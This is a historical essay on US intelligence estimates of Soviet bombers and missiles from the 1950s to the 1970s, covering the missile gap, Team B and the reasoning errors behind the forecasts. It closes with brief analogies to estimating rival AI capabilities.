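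Early in 1956 General Nathan Twining, the Air Force chief of staff, told the Senate Armed Services Committee that the Soviets already had more Bisons than the United States had B-52s. He said they could keep that lead for some time if their production followed the Air Force's forecast. On 16 April a subcommittee under Senator Stuart Symington, a Democrat who had been the first Secretary of the Air Force, opened hearings. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Symington Subcommittee’s Airpower Findings* (1957) quotes the subcommittee's instructions to examine whether policies and appropriations were adequate for the Air Force to carry out its missions. The inquiry soon expanded to cover Army and Navy airpower.

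Allen Dulles, the head of the CIA, told a subcommittee of the same committee that April that the intelligence agencies disagreed about the production of Bears. The senators asked him to come back with an agreed number. Dulles had already stopped his own staff from challenging the Air Force's figures in the March estimate, leaving the Army, the Navy and the State Department to record in a footnote that there might be far fewer bombers. In August 1956 the agencies compromised. They agreed on lower figures for current production, 40 Bisons and 40 Bears, but kept high figures for the future, 500 Bisons and 300 Bears by mid-1960. Together, these figures implied that Soviet production was about to rise sharply.

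It is hard to say how much the hearings and the scare added to spending on B-52s, because Eisenhower had already accelerated the programme after the hydrogen bomb test of 1953. Later in 1956 the Air Force asked for more B-52s to catch up with the Soviets, and the White House refused. By then Eisenhower had photographs he could not show to Congress.

### What the U-2 changed

The photographs came from the U-2, a CIA aircraft that flew at about 70,000 feet, too high for Soviet fighters to reach. Its first flight over the Soviet Union, on 4 July 1956, crossed several major airfields to look for Bisons. The next day another U-2 photographed the Fili factory. By 10 July, U-2s had made eight flights beyond the Iron Curtain, five of them over the Soviet Union. Eisenhower then suspended the flights after a Soviet protest.

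The Air Force had claimed that the Soviets had almost 100 Bisons. The photographs covered nine long-range bomber bases and showed no Bisons at any of them. This was strong evidence against a large existing fleet, but as the Cold War Museum's *The Impact of U.S. Aerial Reconnaissance during the Early Cold War (1947-1962)* points out, it did not by itself settle what the factories were producing. A photograph of an airfield in July 1956 also couldn't show how many bombers would be there in 1960.

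The official forecasts were slow to fall. The August 1956 compromise came a few weeks after the U-2 flights, while photo analysts were still working through the film. In November, the CIA began issuing lower production figures without naming their source. Some members of Congress, who did not know about the U-2, suspected that the Air Force had inflated the old figures to get funding or that the White House had lowered the new ones to cut spending.

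Even CIA staff allowed for a late surge in bomber production. Their 1957 memo, *Desirability of Interim Revision of Estimate on Soviet Heavy Bomber Strength*, warned that counts based on observed deliveries were minimums and mentioned some inconclusive evidence that monthly Bison production at Plant 23, the Fili factory, was "at last increasing".

Later that year Dulles asked his deputy, Air Force general Charles Cabell, to get the two sides to agree again. Payne and his division chief, Edward Proctor, heard the Air Force's case and refused to accept its production rates. Cabell did not press them. So the November 1957 estimate, NIE 11-4-57 (CIA 1957), contained both views without saying whose they were. The lower figure for current strength was 90 heavy bombers, based on "unusually good evidence" from Fili and thinner evidence about the Bear. The higher figure, 150, assumed that an additional,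 unknown factory was making Bisons, but analysts had almost no evidence of one. NIE 11-4-57 still forecast between 400 and 600 heavy bombers for mid-1960.

The same estimate contained an error in the other direction. The CIA and its partners had counted about 850 Badgers, a medium-range jet bomber, but in May 1955 they had predicted 650 for that date. Soviet factories had been building plenty of bombers, but mostly Badgers, which could reach the United States only on a one-way mission.

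Forecasts of the Soviet bomber fleet fell sharply in 1958. John Eisenhower, the president's son and a White House aide, compared the new estimate with the old one for his father's staff. *Memorandum From John Eisenhower to Goodpaster* shows that the forecast for 1960 fell from 400–600 heavy bombers and tankers to 100–200. Analysts now thought that the Soviets had probably decided "within the last year or so" against a rapid build-up. That explanation made the earlier forecasts look more reasonable, since it implied that the Soviets had once intended to build the larger fleet.

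| Date of estimate | Heavy bombers credited at the time | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| August 1954 | One Bison seen that April | 250 Bisons by 1959 |
| May 1955 | 20 Bisons, 20 Bears | 400 Bisons, 300 Bears by mid-1959 |
| March 1956 | 40 Bisons, 35 Bears | 400 Bisons, 300 Bears by mid-1959 |
| August 1956 | 40 Bisons, 40 Bears | 500 Bisons, 300 Bears by mid-1960 |
| November 1957 | 90–150 in total | 400–600 in total by mid-1960 |
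| 1958 | 100–125 in total | 100–200 in total by mid-1960 |

The Soviet Union stopped making Bisons in 1963, after building only about 90, including tankers. It kept about 100 Bears in its long-range force during the Cold War and built others for jobs such as naval reconnaissance.

### A forecasting error

American forecasts of the Soviet bomber force were wrong by hundreds of aircraft, while the agreed counts of existing bombers were wrong by tens. The Air Force's own counts in 1956 were much too high. The agreed figure of 40 Bisons in August 1956 fits well with the 65 that analysts thought the Fili plant had built a year later. The forecast of 500 Bisons in the same August document was more than five times the number the Soviets ever built.

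By the definition used here, that forecast was inflated. The CIA's *Post-Mortem on NIE 11-4-56* (1956), written seven weeks after the August estimate, came close to admitting this. It judged that estimates of current Soviet strength were probably sounder than before, but that longer-range military predictions still suffered from a lack of direct evidence and from ignorance of how Soviet leaders weighed their choices. Analysts had filled that gap by assuming that the Soviets would follow the same path as the United States, from copies of the B-29 to a large fleet of jets like the B-52. But the Soviets seem never to have been satisfied with the Bison, and by the late 1950s they had decided to concentrate on long-range missiles.

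## The missile gap, 1957–1961

American analysts had barely begun to abandon their prediction of a huge Soviet bomber fleet when they started predicting a huge Soviet missile force. On 26 August 1957 the Soviet Union announced that it had tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), a weapon that could reach the United States in about half an hour and that nobody knew how to stop. On 4 October it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. According to David (2020), a curator at the Smithsonian's air and space museum, American intelligence had missed practically every important breakthrough in the Soviet missile programme, including these two. As after the Soviet hydrogen bomb, the analysts' most recent mistake was to underestimate Soviet progress.

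U.S. intelligence then greatly overestimated the Soviet missile force. In 1960 the CIA forecast that the Soviets would have 150 ICBMs on launchers by the middle of 1961, and the Air Force forecast 200. The actual number was four. Politicians called the expected Soviet lead the "missile gap", but by 1961 the United States was ahead.

### From Sputnik to September 1961

The first alarm came from a panel of outside experts, which gave President Eisenhower its report on 7 November 1957. It became known as the Gaither report, after Rowan Gaither, the panel's first head. Congress's Joint Committee on Defense Production reprinted it in 1976 as *Deterrence and Survival in the Nuclear Age*. The government had asked mainly how to protect civilians in a nuclear attack, but the panel also looked at the military balance and warned that the Soviet threat might become critical in 1959 or early 1960. The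 panel recommended fallout shelters across the country, better protection for American bombers and more offensive weapons.

Five days later the intelligence agencies forecast that the Soviets could have 500 operational ICBMs by the end of 1962, or a year sooner with a crash programme. The United States planned to have 65 by 1961. Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain* collects the CIA's own histories of the affair and a chapter by the journalist Fred Kaplan. He thinks the 500 came from Air Force analysts, who had earlier calculated that the Soviets would need about 500 long-range bombers to destroy their presumed targets in America. When the bombers failed to appear, Kaplan writes, the analysts changed "bombers" to "ICBMs" and kept the number. The match could be a coincidence, but nobody had solid evidence for 500 or any other number. CIA analysts who had just won the argument about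 bombers accepted the missile figure.

Doubts began in 1958, when the Soviets almost stopped testing ICBMs. By that summer they had fired only six. Thomas Lanphier, an executive at Convair, which made the American Atlas missile, told Senator Symington that the true number was much higher, and Symington took him to see Allen Dulles at the CIA. Investigators found nothing to support the claim. They guessed that Lanphier's sources in the Air Force had also counted tests of shorter-range missiles, which the radar in Turkey could detect as well as ICBMs.

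Lanphier had one good argument. In Convair's experience, a missile needed at least twenty tests before anyone could rely on it, so a country that had run six was not close to deploying a hundred. He concluded that the CIA had missed some tests. The other possibility was that the forecast was wrong, which the CIA took more than a year to accept.

In August 1959 a group of missile experts under Laurence Hyland of Hughes Aircraft reviewed the evidence for Dulles. They had expected the Soviets to have run 30 to 40 tests by then, but the count was 25. They concluded that the Soviet programme was moving at a "deliberate" pace and was not a crash effort. The next estimate, approved in February 1960, put the Soviets at 35 launchers by mid-1960 and 140 to 200 by mid-1961. The Air Force's figure for mid-1961 was 185, within the agreed range. The Air Force disagreed only about later years, so its wanting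 more missiles can't explain the whole overestimate.

By August 1960 the agencies could no longer agree on a single forecast. Their estimate, which appears in the State Department's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid–1965*, set out three possible Soviet programmes, and each agency picked the one it believed. Together they added 36 dissenting footnotes.

By the following May the CIA had cut its figure for mid-1961 to between 50 and 100. CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961) acknowledges that a "rigid interpretation" of the evidence could give fewer than 50. In September every agency but the Air Force settled on 10 to 25.

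| Date of estimate | Forecast for | CIA | Air Force | Army and Navy | Launchers later counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 1960 | Mid-1961 | 150 | 200 | 50 | 4 |
| August 1960 | Mid-1963 | 400 | 700 | 200 | 91 |
| June 1961 | Mid-1961 | 50–100 | At least 120 | "A few" | 4 |
| June 1961 | Mid-1963 | 150–300 | 550 | 100–200 | 91 |
| September 1961 | Autumn 1961 | 10–25 | About 50 | 10–25 | 4 (mid-1961) |
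| September 1961 | Mid-1963 | 75–125 | About 250 | 75–125 | 91 |

The Army and Navy estimates came closest to the true number of Soviet missiles, but probably not because their analysis was better. As in the bomber dispute, both services had budgetary reasons to prefer a low number. According to Kaplan, the head of naval intelligence had also refused for years to believe that the Soviets had an atomic bomb. Given that record, it was reasonable for colleagues to ignore his low missile figures.

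### Why the error lasted

The U-2 spy planes photographed the Soviet test sites well, but they covered too little of the rest of the country to rule out operational missiles there. Eisenhower stopped the flights for sixteen months at the height of the controversy, partly because of Soviet protests. When they resumed, one of the main targets was Plesetsk, in the far north, where analysts suspected a missile base. The Soviets shot down Francis Gary Powers on his way there on 1 May 1960, which ended U-2 flights over the Soviet Union.

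Some simple arithmetic shows how much the missing coverage mattered. Suppose the Soviets had n missile complexes scattered at random over the areas that could hold them, and photographs covered a fraction c of those areas. The chance of seeing none of the complexes is (1 − c)^n. With eight launchers to a complex, a force of 200 needs 25 complexes. If photographs cover 5% of the likely areas, the chance of missing all 25 is 0.95^25, or about 28%, so an analyst who has found nothing can still reasonably believe in the force. At 50% coverage the chance is about one in 33 million. (Soviet planners might have chosen places the Americans had not photographed, which would weaken the evidence in both cases.)

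A large Soviet ICBM force could have been detected without photographs. Roland Inlow, one of the CIA's leading missile analysts, worked out from American experience that a force of 500 ICBMs would need hundreds of thousands of construction workers, perhaps half a million. Someone should have noticed a workforce that large. The Army's intelligence chief made a similar point in an August 1960 footnote, complaining that dismissing negative evidence as insufficient led to "unrealistic over-estimation". He was right, but most of his colleagues still expected the missiles to be found.

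American analysts expected the Soviets to deploy the SS-6, their first ICBM, because they were still testing it, and the analysts assumed that a country that keeps testing a missile means to deploy it. The SS-6 was a good rocket but a poor weapon, because it weighed about 500,000 pounds, needed enormous supporting facilities and ran on very cold fuel that could not stay in the missile for long. American analysts later concluded that around 1958 Soviet leaders had chosen to deploy only a handful and wait for a smaller missile. Unaware of that choice at the time, the analysts took early preparations for the next generation of missiles as signs that the SS-6 was being deployed more widely.

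Without direct evidence, US analysts relied on their beliefs about Soviet factories and aims. Air Force analysts measured the floor space of missile plants, assumed the Soviets would use it efficiently, and projected additional plants for later years. The same method had earlier produced estimates that included hundreds of bombers that did not exist. The CIA (1961) acknowledged in an annex to its June estimate that it relied much more on indirect evidence and "insights" into Soviet military thinking for missiles than for bombers.

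Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, encouraged the belief in a missile gap. In February 1959 he announced that his country had "organized the mass production" of ICBMs, and a CIA paper that June treated the claim as fact. It was plausible, since the test launches were real and the same rocket had put Sputnik into orbit. But Khrushchev had an obvious reason to exaggerate, because he didn't have to pay for missiles that Americans only believed he had. Even his cuts to the Soviet army made the claim more believable. The CIA's historians explain that to an informed analyst, a smaller army looked like a necessary step toward an all-out drive for missiles and bombers.

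During the 1960 election campaign, senators such as Symington and John Kennedy, the Democratic candidate, attacked the Eisenhower administration for letting the Soviets get ahead. They had mostly heard the Air Force's figures and did not know about the U-2. In January 1960 the defence secretary, Thomas Gates, told Congress that there was no gap, because the agencies now estimated what the Soviets intended to build instead of what they could build. This was a better method, but to suspicious senators in an election year it sounded as though the administration had got rid of the gap by changing how it was estimated.

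The campaign does not seem to have raised the CIA's secret estimates, which were already falling. It mostly kept the public afraid of numbers that the CIA was abandoning. Even experts with security clearances had outdated information. RAND, which worked for the Air Force, stopped receiving the national estimates after 1958, when the forecasts were highest. Its strategists tested whether their conclusions would hold if the Soviets attacked with only 150 or 250 missiles. They thought these assumptions were more than reasonable, and did not know that some agencies were predicting 50.

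### Satellites and a spy

A Corona spy satellite first returned usable film of the Soviet Union in August 1960, on the programme's fourteenth attempt. That mission gave the CIA more usable photographs of the country than all 24 U-2 flights together. The pictures were blurrier than the U-2's, but by the following summer they had shown that many suspected missile sites were not missile sites, and had revealed two real ones under construction.

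Human sources supplied part of the explanation. In October 1960 Moscow Radio reported that Marshal Nedelin, who commanded the Soviet missile forces, had died in an air crash. Analysts noticed that an unusual number of aircraft had flown to the test site around then, and secret sources later described an explosion that had killed or injured hundreds of people. A new type of missile had blown up on its first launch, which suggested that the Soviets did not plan to rely on the SS-6. In the spring of 1961 Oleg Penkovsky, a colonel in Soviet military intelligence who was spying for Britain and the United States, told his handlers that the missile gap was a hoax and that the large force Khrushchev talked about hardly existed. His word alone would not have been enough, but it agreed with the photographs.

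The State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), dated 21 September, differed from earlier estimates in both its evidence and its method. Analysts believed they now had good coverage of more than half of the areas where missiles were most likely to be. They had found five confirmed or possible launch complexes, so they based their forecast for mid-1963 on complexes. The low figure of roughly 75 launchers came from 10 existing launchers plus eight complexes of eight launchers each (74). The high figure of roughly 125 came from 25 existing launchers plus twelve such complexes (121). The Soviet Union actually had 91 launchers in mid-1963.

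### What the estimates did to policy

Inflated estimates did not make Eisenhower panic. When the Gaither panel briefed him, he said it was essential that "we neither become panicked nor allow ourselves to be complacent" (State Department, *Memorandum of Discussion at the 343d Meeting of the National Security Council*, 1957). He asked how much of the national income Americans could be expected to give up, and remarked that a group in the Kremlin would probably adopt the whole programme regardless of its effect on the people. His secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, thought the country would lose its European allies if it built shelters for Americans and not for Europeans.

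Eisenhower ended the meeting by wondering aloud how long its contents would stay secret. *The Washington Post* soon printed most of the panel's recommendations, according to a later council record in ICAAD's collection of nuclear documents.

In 1958 President Eisenhower had an aide, General Andrew Goodpaster, find out why the Soviet bombers predicted in earlier estimates had not appeared. Goodpaster reported that the estimates had rested on false assumptions about Soviet factories. This private finding made Eisenhower feel safe in resisting the new scare about missiles. Just before leaving office, he said that the missile gap also showed "every sign" of being a fiction, in a speech quoted by Weapons and Warfare, a military history site.

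Eisenhower still spent more on defence. According to the foreword to Congress's 1976 reprint, the Gaither report led to only a slight rise in defence spending, but Bird and Bird count about a dozen strategic weapons programmes that the government started or sped up after the Soviet successes of 1957. It's hard to blame the inflated estimates for all of this, because the Soviets had in fact tested an ICBM first, and an American president would probably have wanted one quickly whatever the CIA predicted for 1962.

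The American programme did not slow in the autumn of 1961, once everyone knew that the Soviets had no lead. It should have slowed if fear of a Soviet lead had been driving it. The Kennedy administration won more money for a range of strategic weapons. According to Gresham, a popular military historian, the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the American bombers and land-based missiles, pressed for some 10,000 Minuteman missiles, ten times the number eventually built. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, admitted in 1967 that the Soviets had had only a small stock of missiles when he took office, but pointed to their technology and industrial capacity to build more.

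McNamara knew roughly what the Soviets had, but he planned for the worst case by preparing for what they could make. So the false estimates probably encouraged American programmes and made it easier to win support for them, but the programmes continued for other reasons. The Air Force, at least, had wanted a large missile force all along.

The scare also led to some worthwhile spending. Partly because of RAND's warnings and the Gaither report, the Air Force spread its bombers over more bases and kept some in the air, so that a surprise attack could not destroy them all. This made American forces safer without making Soviet ones much more vulnerable. But the Air Force resisted putting bombers in hardened underground shelters, which officers said would cost too much. Kaplan suspects that they preferred measures that required more aircraft.

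### The temptation to strike first

A government that fears it will soon fall behind might attack while it still can. Some American officers were thinking about a first strike in these years, but apparently mostly because they expected the United States to be ahead. The American Prospect (1994), which published notes of a briefing given to Kennedy in July 1961, argues that the military had been preparing plans for a pre-emptive attack since 1957 because of America's growing lead in missiles. Some Air Force and CIA leaders apparently expected a window of superiority in late 1963. The 1957 date is odd, since the official estimates of that year predicted a Soviet lead.

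In the summer of 1961, Khrushchev was threatening Western access to West Berlin. Carl Kaysen, a Harvard economist on the White House staff, worked with Henry Rowen of the Pentagon on how the United States might use nuclear weapons if fighting broke out there. The existing war plan horrified them. Under it, a full attack would use more than 3,400 weapons and kill about 54% of the Soviet population (Kaysen 1961, *Strategic Air Planning and Berlin*). Kaysen asked whether this was really an appropriate next step after the defeat of three divisions in Germany.

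Kaysen proposed studying a small surprise raid on the Soviet forces that could hit America. By then he could say there were "at most" eight ICBM sites. He allowed two aiming points for each, making 16, and added 46 bomber bases and 26 staging bases, 88 in all. The staging bases could wait an hour, which left 62 targets for the first wave. Twenty-one of these were close enough to another target for one bomber to hit both, so 41 bombers would be enough. He assumed a quarter would drop out on the way, so he raised the number to 55. He thought the raid might kill between half a million and a million people.

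Kaysen was planning for a war that had already started, not a preventive attack, and he was trying to make that war less terrible. He acknowledged that there might be more missile sites than he thought, that bombers might have moved, and that submarines might be at sea. If the Soviets landed only a few megatons on American cities, between 5 and 13 million people would die. He assumed that each Soviet ICBM carried a seven-megaton warhead, so a single surviving missile could be enough to kill that many.

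Kennedy was interested in Kaysen's idea of a limited first strike. He sent the military questions about it and about false alarms, and on 20 September he met General Thomas Power, the head of SAC. Burr (2001) reports in *New Documents from the Kennedy Administration* that Power did not believe the new, low estimate of Soviet missiles and advised that, if general war was inevitable, the United States should strike first once it had located the key targets. Kennedy did not comment on this advice but asked how long the Soviets needed to launch. They needed five to ten minutes for a missile on full alert and up to three hours for a cold one. In October the Joint Chiefs defended their existing plan and did not pursue Kaysen's idea. Meanwhile, Kennedy was writing privately to Khrushchev to seek a settlement.

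Better information seems to have made a first strike more practical while removing one reason to want it. As long as Washington believed in a hundred or more missiles it could not find, no one could plan to destroy them, so Khrushchev's bluff gave the Soviet Union some protection. Photographs from the Corona satellites ended that protection, but they also showed that the United States was well ahead and could therefore wait. Leaders considered a first-strike plan in September 1961 because they might lose a battle over Berlin. They were held back by the chance that even one or two Soviet weapons would survive, which no realistic improvement in the photographs could have ruled out.

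### Calling the bluff

On 21 October 1961 Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy defence secretary, gave business leaders a speech that Kennedy had approved. He said that the Iron Curtain was "not so impenetrable" that Americans had to accept the Kremlin's boasts, and that any enemy move that brought American nuclear forces into play would be an act of self-destruction. He did not reveal how few missiles the Soviets had.

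Gilpatric's speech probably surprised Moscow less than one might expect. The columnist Joseph Alsop had leaked the main finding of the September estimate in a national newspaper within four days. Khrushchev had also dropped his Berlin deadline on 17 October, before the speech, so the speech did not cause that decision. Gilpatric did give Soviet leaders, who had always known that they were weak, official confirmation that Washington knew it too.

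Historians disagree about how much this exposure influenced Khrushchev's decision to send missiles to Cuba the following year. According to the September estimate, the Soviets had 250 to 300 launchers for medium-range missiles, which could hit Europe but not the United States. The exposure may have mattered because moving some of these missiles to Cuba was a quick way to make up for the ICBMs Khrushchev lacked.

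In *The Real Cuban Missile Crisis*, Schwarz (2013) puts more weight on the Jupiter nuclear missiles that Kennedy deployed near the Soviet Union, and on Moscow's suspicion that Washington found a first strike attractive. Schwarz thinks the suspicion was justified because the administration had "strongly considered" a first strike during the Berlin crisis. Burr writes that officials "briefly considered" one, which is closer to what the documents show. Other historians stress Khrushchev's wish to protect Cuba from an American invasion.

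These explanations are compatible. The Jupiters were more frightening to the Soviet Union because it had only four ICBMs, and more frightening still once the Americans knew this. The exposure of his bluff probably made Khrushchev more willing to take risks, but there is no good way to separate its effect from that of the weakness the bluff had hidden.

### Mistaken sprints and AI

People who worry about an AI race often cite the missile gap as a warning. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’* uses it as one of two examples of a "mistaken sprint", in which a country rushes to build a weapon because it wrongly believes that a rival is ahead. The other is the American atomic bomb project, which scientists joined because they feared a German bomb, although Germany had decided in June 1942 against an all-out effort. According to the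 article, both sprints brought dangerous weapons into the world sooner than necessary.

The paper adds that such mistakes may be especially likely with AI, because software is harder to verify than older military technology. The AI researcher Missy Cummings has pointed out that a country could easily fake an advance and send its rivals chasing something that may not be achievable. Khrushchev misled rivals with real rockets, so a staged AI demonstration should be able to do the same.

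The article's argument is sensible, but its history is a little oversimplified. It repeats a claim that the 1961 estimate gave the Soviets "exactly four" ICBMs. The estimate was 10 to 25, and analysts arrived at four only later. American leaders who slowed down in September 1961 would have been relying on a range that the Air Force told them was too low. The article also accepts that the atomic scientists were right to rush in 1942, given what they knew, and this concession makes its lesson harder to apply during a race.

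Intelligence collection eventually ended the missile gap, but it might not end an AI gap. American analysts thought in 1961 that a missile complex took more than eighteen months to build. A complex also needed a railway and stayed in one place, so overhead photographs could eventually show whether the gap existed. Radars could also record every test flight. Photographs of data centres don't show which models are inside, so a foreign intelligence service could have excellent pictures of every large AI site in the United States and still know roughly as little about American models as the CIA knew about Soviet missiles in 1958.

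Another difference is that Khrushchev boasted in public to conceal a weakness, while an AI company with an unreleased model may be concealing a strength. Scepticism about boasts does not help a state detect a capability that nobody has boasted about, so a state that learned only scepticism from the missile gap could underestimate its rival.

The Bulletin article recommends a vigorous effort to learn what rivals can do, as does almost everyone who writes about the missile gap. This would surely improve estimates, but it can also reveal targets. Kaysen's list of targets came from the same photographs that corrected the CIA's numbers, and a state that discovered where a rival's best AI was running would also know where to attack.

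## Estimates of Soviet forces that ran low, then high, 1962–1989

In September 1961 American analysts finally got the Soviet missile force about right. For most of the following decade they forecast too few missiles.

In 1974 the strategist Albert Wohlstetter compared American forecasts of Soviet missiles in the 1960s with later counts and found that the forecasts had repeatedly been too low. He was disputing the belief, encouraged by the bomber gap and the missile gap, that analysts who cannot see a rival's forces always overestimate them.

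### Too few missiles

The secret estimates, which the CIA has since declassified, show the same thing. Garthoff, who worked on the CIA's estimates around the time of the missile gap, goes through them year by year in *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*.

| Date of estimate | Forecast for | ICBM launchers forecast | Launchers later counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 1963 | 1969 | 400–700 | 858 |
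| October 1964 | Mid-1970 | 400–700 | 1,371 |
| October 1965 | Mid-1970 | 500–800 | 1,371 |
| October 1965 | Mid-1975 | 500–1,000 | 1,601 |
| October 1966 | Mid-1976 | 800–1,200 | 1,601 |

The real force was bigger than the top of the range in every row, and almost twice as big for the 1964 forecast. Even the Air Force, which had exaggerated the most during the missile gap, expected no more than 900 launchers by 1970.

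The analysts' errors came from misjudging what Soviet leaders wanted, not from poor photographs. In both 1963 and 1966, they counted the existing missiles accurately and forecast the next year or two well. But in their 1965 forecast, they assumed that Moscow wanted "a satisfactory deterrent", which would require only a few hundred well-protected missiles. In 1964 the agencies agreed, without dissent, that the Soviets would not try to match the total number of American missiles and bombers. Garthoff finds this hard to understand, since the United States also mainly wanted to deter an attack and had decided that it needed more than 1,000 ICBMs.

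Analysts were overestimating other Soviet weapons at the same time. In the late 1960s they forecast that the Soviet Union would have up to 7,000 anti-missile launchers. It built one anti-missile system, around Moscow, and later agreed by treaty to limit it to 100 launchers. An internal review of February 1976, which Garthoff reprints, suggests that analysts overestimated because the Soviets had previously spent heavily on air defences with serious weaknesses, and analysts expected them to do so again.

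US intelligence agencies underestimated the Soviet Union's shorter-range missile force during the missile gap period, even as they forecast far too many ICBMs. In February 1960 they thought 250 launchers for shorter-range missiles would meet Soviet needs, but by mid-1964 the Soviet Union had 709. These were aimed at targets in Europe and Asia that American analysts regarded as secondary.

Wohlstetter's finding refutes the idea that uncertainty always inflates estimates, but it is weaker evidence that estimates usually run low. A comparison that starts in 1962 leaves out the missile gap. The five forecasts in the table are also not independent, because analysts kept the same assumption about Soviet aims from year to year and may have repeated one mistake.

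Wohlstetter wanted to discredit the phrase "arms race", which suggested that each side was reacting to an exaggerated view of the other. Gray (1982), in *Understanding the Arms Race*, agreed that the phrase misled as much as it informed, but thought people had some reason to use it, because each country was "almost desperately attentive" to the other's programmes. The American record of the 1960s shows that a government can watch a rival that closely and still underestimate its forces.

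### Team B

The low forecasts convinced some influential people that the CIA was naive about Soviet aims, especially after the Soviet Union overtook the United States in number of ICBMs in 1969. In the mid-1970s several hard-line members of the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel of outside advisers, asked for a group of sceptics to see the same secret data as the official analysts and write a rival estimate. CIA director William Colby refused, but his successor, George Bush, agreed in 1976.

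The group that examined Soviet aims became known as Team B, while two smaller panels looked at missile accuracy and air defences. Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian of Russia, led Team B. Its advisers included Paul Nitze, who had helped write the Gaither report in 1957, and Paul Wolfowitz, then at the government's arms control agency. According to the CIA's *The B Team Report on Soviet Objectives*, the organisers chose the members "by design" from people who thought Soviet policy was more threatening than others recognised.

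Team B's instructions, as given in its report, the CIA's *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (1976), were to determine "whether a good case could be made" that Soviet aims were more ambitious, and so more threatening, than the official estimates suggested. This test was easy to pass, because people can make a good case for many false claims. Nobody appointed another team to look for a good case that the estimates were already too alarming. Team B also had only twelve weeks, which it admitted was not enough.

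Team B's main charge was that American analysts were "mirror-imaging", or assuming that Soviet leaders thought like Americans. Americans saw nuclear war as mutual suicide, so the analysts supposed that Soviet leaders did too, and explained the whole Soviet build-up as an effort to deter attack. Team B thought Soviet leaders believed they could fight and win a nuclear war. It concluded that they were striving for superiority and might expect to be strong enough within ten years to challenge the West directly, and that the threat could peak as early as 1980 to 1983.

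The charge of mirror-imaging was a fair criticism of the 1960s forecasts. Team B could point to a second serious underestimate. New evidence, some of it from a person who had seen the Soviet military budget, put Soviet military spending in 1970 at twice the American estimate. But Team B also argued that the needs of the civilian economy did not limit Soviet nuclear forces and were unlikely to do so soon. The growth of Soviet military spending was just then slowing. In 1982 CIA analysts calculated that it had averaged about 2% a year since 1976, not the 4% to 5% they had been reporting, and that spending on weapons had hardly grown.

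| Subject | Team B in 1976 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Backfire bombers | Perhaps 500 by early 1984 | 235 |
| SS-16, a mobile ICBM | The programme would "continue apace" | The Soviets deployed none |
| SS-20, a shorter-range missile | The Soviets could quickly turn it into an ICBM | They never did |
| Finding submarines without sound | The Soviets might already have working systems | No such threat appeared |

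Garthoff judges that almost all of Team B's criticisms were wrong. He was an official estimator and so not a neutral judge, but the later counts support him. The editors who reprinted parts of the U.S. Department of State's *Intelligence Report of Team B* (1976) in 2025 still credit the team with exposing mirror-imaging and other bad habits. That seems reasonable, though avoiding those habits did not make the team's own forecasts any better.

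The Backfire, a new medium-sized bomber, is a good example. The agencies disagreed about whether the Soviets meant it for attacks on the United States or only for targets closer to home. Most of them thought it could fly about 2,800 nautical miles and return without refuelling, but a newer analysis put the figure at 1,850 to 2,100.

Team B replied that these distances hardly mattered, because the aircraft could refuel in the air. It acknowledged that the Soviets had few tanker aircraft, that Backfire crews had done little refuelling, and that the planes flew short training missions from bases poorly placed for reaching America. But it forecast a force of 500 Backfires and argued that these, together with a smaller new attack aircraft called the Fencer, would be more than the Soviets needed for Europe and China, so some of the Backfires were probably meant for use against the United States.

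The Soviet Union ended up with fewer than half as many Backfires as forecast, and trained and based them for missions around its borders, as the CIA had expected. Team B had criticised others for reasoning from American practice, but it did the same when it pointed out that the US Air Force planned to send its own medium bomber, the FB-111, against the Soviet Union with the help of refuelling.

### The submarine detector nobody found

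The United States kept many of its nuclear missiles on submarines, which were the hardest part of its force to destroy because the Soviets could not find them. Navies hunt submarines mostly by listening, but since the 1960s Soviet scientists had also been studying other methods, such as measuring magnetism or the disturbance a submarine leaves in the water. The official 1975 estimate gave the Soviets little chance of finding and tracking American missile submarines in the open ocean within ten years.

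Team B objected that, given how much the Soviets had invested, "the absence of a deployed system by this time is difficult to understand." It suggested that the Soviets might already have deployed some systems that American intelligence had not recognised.

Team B wrote that the Soviets "could" have such systems and asked for a thorough review by neutral scientists. People sometimes misreport this as a claim that the lack of evidence proved the systems existed. Team B was right to complain that the official estimate put the chance of success at practically zero even though analysts admitted they knew little about the research.

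Team B's reasoning was still bad, because it gave no weight in the passage to the possibility that the research had failed. It argued that ten years of heavy spending ought to have produced a result, and that since American intelligence had not seen one, the Soviets were perhaps hiding it. Failure would explain the lack of a system at least as well. Heavy spending shows that a government wants something, but it is only weak evidence that its scientists can make it work.

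An unsuccessful search for a Soviet detector should make an analyst less confident that one exists, but it doesn't rule one out. Suppose she starts with a 30% belief that the Soviets have deployed a detector. She thinks American intelligence would have a 50% chance of noticing one, and would never report one that wasn't there. Out of 100 such cases, the Soviets have a detector in 30, and American intelligence misses it in 15 of those. It also finds nothing in the 70 cases without a detector. A detector is therefore present in 15 of the 85 cases where nothing is found, so her belief should fall to about 18%.

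If the chance of noticing is only 5%, the same calculation gives 29%, and the search has told her almost nothing. In general, if p is the initial belief and d is the chance of noticing a detector that exists, the belief after finding nothing is

p × (1 − d) / (1 − p × d).

This can never be higher than p. The analyst's 30% estimate already allows for everything she might see. Since a sighting would raise it to 100%, the lack of one must lower it, or leave it unchanged if she had no chance of seeing anything.

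Silence can, however, be a reason for suspicion if an innocent rival would have said something. If Soviet scientists had published regularly on magnetic detection and then suddenly stopped, analysts would have had good reason to wonder why. Team B had no such silence to point to, and complained instead that American analysts were neglecting substantial evidence about continuing Soviet research.

The best estimate of d depends on what analysts are looking for. Promising laboratory research is easy to hide. But American analysts had some chance of noticing a deployed system, because it has to go on ships or aircraft, crews have to practise with it, and a navy that could follow American submarines would presumably do so from time to time. The internal review of February 1976 had found that Soviet ability to hunt missile submarines was still very low despite vigorous programmes, and the CIA called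 it poor in a 1981 survey. The lack of sightings should therefore have lowered belief in a deployed system a good deal but barely affected belief in promising research.

The same distinction applies to hidden AI models. For a foreign intelligence service with no source inside the company, d is close to zero, and an analyst who finds no sign of such a model should neither rule one out nor treat the secrecy as a sign of something big.

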